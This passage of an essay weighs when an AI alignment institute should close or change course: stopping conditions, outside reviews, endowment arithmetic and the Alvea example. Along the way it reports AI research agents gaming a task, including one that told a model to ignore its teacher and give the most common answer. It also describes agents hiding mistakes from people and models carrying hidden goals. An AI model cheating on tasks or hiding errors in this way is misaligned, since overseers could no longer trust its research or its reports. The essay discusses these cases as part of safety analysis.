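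That work could be very hard. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that automated research could convince people that a dangerous system was safe even if no AI was trying to deceive anyone. Human judgement, they say, is systematically wrong on some of the tasks involved. Developers train research agents partly on human approval, so the agents learn to avoid the mistakes that reviewers notice but not the ones they miss. Some of the remaining mistakes would be unlike human ones. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model being tested that it was in a test. In most sciences later experiments expose such errors, but in alignment research people might discover them only after a developer had released a misaligned system.

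Even correct findings can together lead to a wrong conclusion. Suppose ten studies all suggest that a system is safe, and each has a 10 percent chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is one in ten billion. But if all ten rely on the same assumption, which has a 5 percent chance of being false, the chance is at least 5 percent. Copies of one model tend to miss the same errors, so their studies are probably closer to the second case.

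Bowkis and colleagues worked at Britain's AI Security Institute, which evaluates AI systems and so has an interest in finding that evaluation is needed. Anthropic has the opposite interest, since it would save time and money if its models' research didn't need checking. Yet Anthropic also concluded from its experiment that evaluating ideas, rather than having them, could become the main limit on alignment research. Its agents tried to cheat even on a simple task. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, and told the strong model to give that answer and ignore its teacher.

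There is also some demand for outside judges. The February version of Anthropic's safety policy (Anthropic, 2026) requires independent experts to review the company's reports on the risks of its models in some circumstances, though Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that these are narrow. Anthropic says broader review is not feasible because no well-established organizations exist to do it. An alignment institute with good researchers and no money from AI companies could try to become such an organization.

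But the need for independent judges does not mean that any particular institute should become one. Auditing other people's claims is different from inventing training methods, and some good researchers would find auditing dull or do it badly. An auditor also needs access to unreleased models, which companies can refuse. The institute might need ten people for the job instead of 40. And if the arguments eventually become too hard for any human to follow, as Bowkis and colleagues fear, human judging will become moot too, whether or not the machines are safe.

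### When companies absorb the work

AI companies have attracted alignment researchers since the early 2010s, when, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, people who cared about the subject joined DeepMind and similar organizations for more resources and research time than universities could offer. Companies also have a commercial reason to do some of the research. Customers do not want a programming assistant that cheats on its tests, and Carlsmith expects strong economic pressure to solve the problem of evaluating AI's work in general.

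AI companies also have better research materials, including unreleased models. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 percent on an alignment audit, close to the 72 percent scored by the version Anthropic released after full training. An outside institute could not have run this experiment without Anthropic's help, because the company does not publish half-trained models.

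So an institute that competes with the companies at improving their current models will probably lose, and its board should let those researchers go where they can do more. An institute has the strongest case for carrying on if it does work that a company has a reason to avoid. An outside group can publish evidence that a popular method fails, or study a danger that would delay a product. It can also say that nobody should build the next system, as MIRI does and as Resolution's founders want to be free to do. A board could check whether its institute does such work by listing the institute's papers from the past two years and marking those that an AI company would have been unwilling to publish. If there are hardly any, the institute's independence is of little use to anyone else.

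### When developers build AI differently

An institute's work can also become moot if developers change their methods. A group that has spent a decade learning to interpret one network architecture would lose much of its advantage if the industry moved to another, though the danger would be as great as before.

In that case, closing the whole institute would usually be a mistake, because the founding problem remains and the staff's general skills are still useful. The board should close the projects that depended on the old design and publish their results and tools. It might also keep one or two people on an approach that looks obsolete, if that would cost little and rebuilding the expertise later would cost a lot. Few people in 2019 foresaw what AI would look like in 2026, so the board should not be very confident in its predictions about 2033.

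### If the problem is redefined

The word "alignment" already covers a lot. The ten failures that Chen and colleagues set out to reduce include seeking power and deceiving people, but also leaking personal information and describing men and women differently in reference letters. All ten are real faults, but only some have much to do with a machine that pursues its own goals against its makers' wishes.

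If the field's funding moves toward privacy and bias, an institute can keep its name, staff and reputation while abandoning the problem it was founded to solve. Its leaders may not realize they are following the funding rather than the problem. To check, the board could describe the harm the founders feared without using the word "alignment" and ask which current projects would make that harm less likely. It could also ask the staff whether they would still choose the new work if grants for the old work were just as easy to get.

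The test can favour change. Suppose the founders feared a single superintelligent machine, but the more likely danger turns out to be thousands of ordinary AI agents that slowly take over decisions and hide their mistakes from people. People could lose control either way. The best case for carrying on is that researchers who understand how training produces hidden goals would have a head start on the new version of the problem.

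An alignment institute has a stronger case for closing when the original danger has faded and other groups already work on the problems that "alignment" has come to mean. Social scientists and privacy lawyers, for example, were studying bias and personal data long before alignment researchers took an interest. An institute that joined them late, with the wrong training, would mostly compete with them for grants.

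### Whether to keep the money

A board can easily overlook the cost of taking up a new problem. The institute would have to hire new experts, retrain or dismiss old ones, replace some equipment, and spend a year or two on projects that an experienced group would know to avoid. If this wasted 20 percent of the $80 million endowment, $64 million would be left for useful work. If the institute instead closed and gave the money to the best outside organization already working in the field, that organization would have the full $80 million. To do as much good, the institute would have to be at least 1.25 times (80/64) as effective with each remaining dollar.

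If changing problems wastes a share w of the money, the institute has to be 1/(1 − w) times as effective. That is 1.67 times if 40 percent is wasted and 2 times if 50 percent is. The National Foundation's first decade after polio suggests that boards should not assume there will be little waste.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the institute. The best grantee may be a group of eight people who could not spend $80 million well, so the board should compare the institute with the several groups that would share the money. Choosing them would take time, and some choices would be bad. If giving the money away wasted 5 percent, the hurdle would fall from 1.25 to about 1.19.

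Some institutes could meet this threshold. A team that had built the best tools for detecting hidden goals in AI models might well be more than 1.25 times as good as anyone else at a closely related job, such as checking whether a country's AI systems complied with a treaty. A team that moved to pandemics or nuclear weapons would be much less likely to meet it, because others in those fields have decades of experience. In either case, the board should have to name the grantees it thinks the institute can beat, which O'Connor's foundation seems not to have done.

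### Preparing to stop

An institute should do most of its preparation while its problem is plainly unsolved and nobody's job is in danger.

An alignment institute should begin by writing down stopping conditions, one for each kind of obsolescence. The board might treat alignment as solved only if an outside panel, including at least two well-known sceptics, put the probability that it is solved above the threshold the board had calculated. To test whether its work is moot, the institute could borrow from TasteVal and have outsiders compare its proposals with an AI system's, without knowing which were which. If they preferred the AI system's proposals two years in a row, the board would have to justify continuing to produce research. The problem might count as redefined if less than half of the budget goes to the harm the founders described.

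The board should also schedule an outside review, perhaps every two years, and hold it whether or not anyone thinks a condition has been met. Fixed-term research bodies have a closing date for the same reason, but an alignment institute cannot predict how long its problem will last, so a date for a decision suits it better. The reviewers should publish their findings, and the board should publish its response within a few months.

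If the reviewers conclude that the old work is over, the board should first vote on that conclusion, with closing the institute as the default. It should vote on any new purpose at a later meeting, after seeing the comparison with outside grantees. A board that makes both decisions together may keep the institute open just because a new project is attractive.

The institute has to set aside money for its remaining duties before funding anything else. Six months' pay for 40 people who cost $250,000 a year each comes to $5 million. Maintaining software and datasets that other researchers rely on might cost $300,000 a year, or $3 million over ten years. That is already a tenth of the endowment. Alignment institutes may also keep deliberately misaligned models from their experiments, which somebody has to store securely or delete.

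Finally, the institute needs a plan for its data, tools and staff. Alvea, a biotechnology company with both investors and donors, is a good model. It started in late 2021 to develop a DNA vaccine against the Omicron variant of COVID-19 that could be stored at room temperature. It says it went from founding to a first clinical trial of a new drug faster than any startup before it. But as the pandemic changed, the case for the vaccine weakened, and the company dropped it before the trial's follow-up had finished.

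Alvea then spent about a year looking for another use for its ability to develop drugs quickly. It researched new technologies itself and offered its methods to other biotechnology companies. Its leaders decided that none of this was promising enough to justify years more effort and money. According to Alvea, they returned the remaining funds to investors, worked to transfer the vaccine technologies to partner companies, and helped start Panoplia Laboratories, a nonprofit for early research on medical countermeasures. About 50 people had worked at Alvea.

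This is the company's own account, and it omits how many of the technologies other organizations adopted. But Alvea made a fair attempt to find a new problem, then stopped while it still had money to return. Its leaders also dealt with each asset separately, so a partner company could use a vaccine technology without taking on the whole staff, and a new nonprofit could pursue the early research without inheriting Alvea's investors.

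An American charity could copy all of this except the refund. The IRS's *Charity* guidance explains that a charity that dissolves must pass its assets to another charitable purpose, or to a government for a public purpose. The board can choose the recipients, but it cannot return an endowment to its donors. It would therefore do well to agree on a list of possible recipients in advance and update it at each review.

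### When written conditions go out of date

The obvious objection is that AI changes so fast that conditions a board writes in 2026 may make no sense by the time it needs them.

Anthropic's experience supports the objection. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to stricter safeguards if its models reached certain levels of ability. By 2026 the company had found these levels "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but it says that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. The changelog in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions up to July 2026, five of them from that year.

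The February version also dropped what many people had understood as a promise to pause if Anthropic could not make its models safe enough. The company's reasons included the danger of falling behind less careful competitors. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi thought that the requirements had changed "somewhat when inconvenient". Williams and Freund are more sympathetic, but they describe a weakness that any institute should take seriously. Crossing a threshold would have obliged Anthropic to take very burdensome measures, so the company had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one. Staff who would lose their jobs if alignment were "solved" likewise have an incentive not to declare it solved.

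For this reason, meeting a stopping condition should lead to a public review and a decision, rather than close the institute automatically. People have less reason to deny that the condition has been met if the only immediate consequence is a review. Someone other than the staff should also judge whether it has been met. Williams and Freund criticize Anthropic's new policy because the company still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

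The board will need to revise its conditions, and should do so at the scheduled review. It should not change a condition that reviewers are already examining. It should publish the old and new versions side by side, with its reasons, so that anyone can see whether successive changes have all made closing less likely.

Shlegeris's 2019 list gives some idea of which criteria last. His panel of four is a worse choice now because Amodei runs Anthropic, whose models the panel would have to judge. He also seems to have been wrong to expect that everyone would notice when machines became better at the research. But it is still as useful to ask, as he did, whether the world would do enough without him. His numerical condition is also still useful. He said he would probably do something else if he put the chance of human-level AI within 50 years below 30 percent. Both criteria concern the danger and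 his contribution to reducing it, and neither depends on how anyone builds or tests an AI system.
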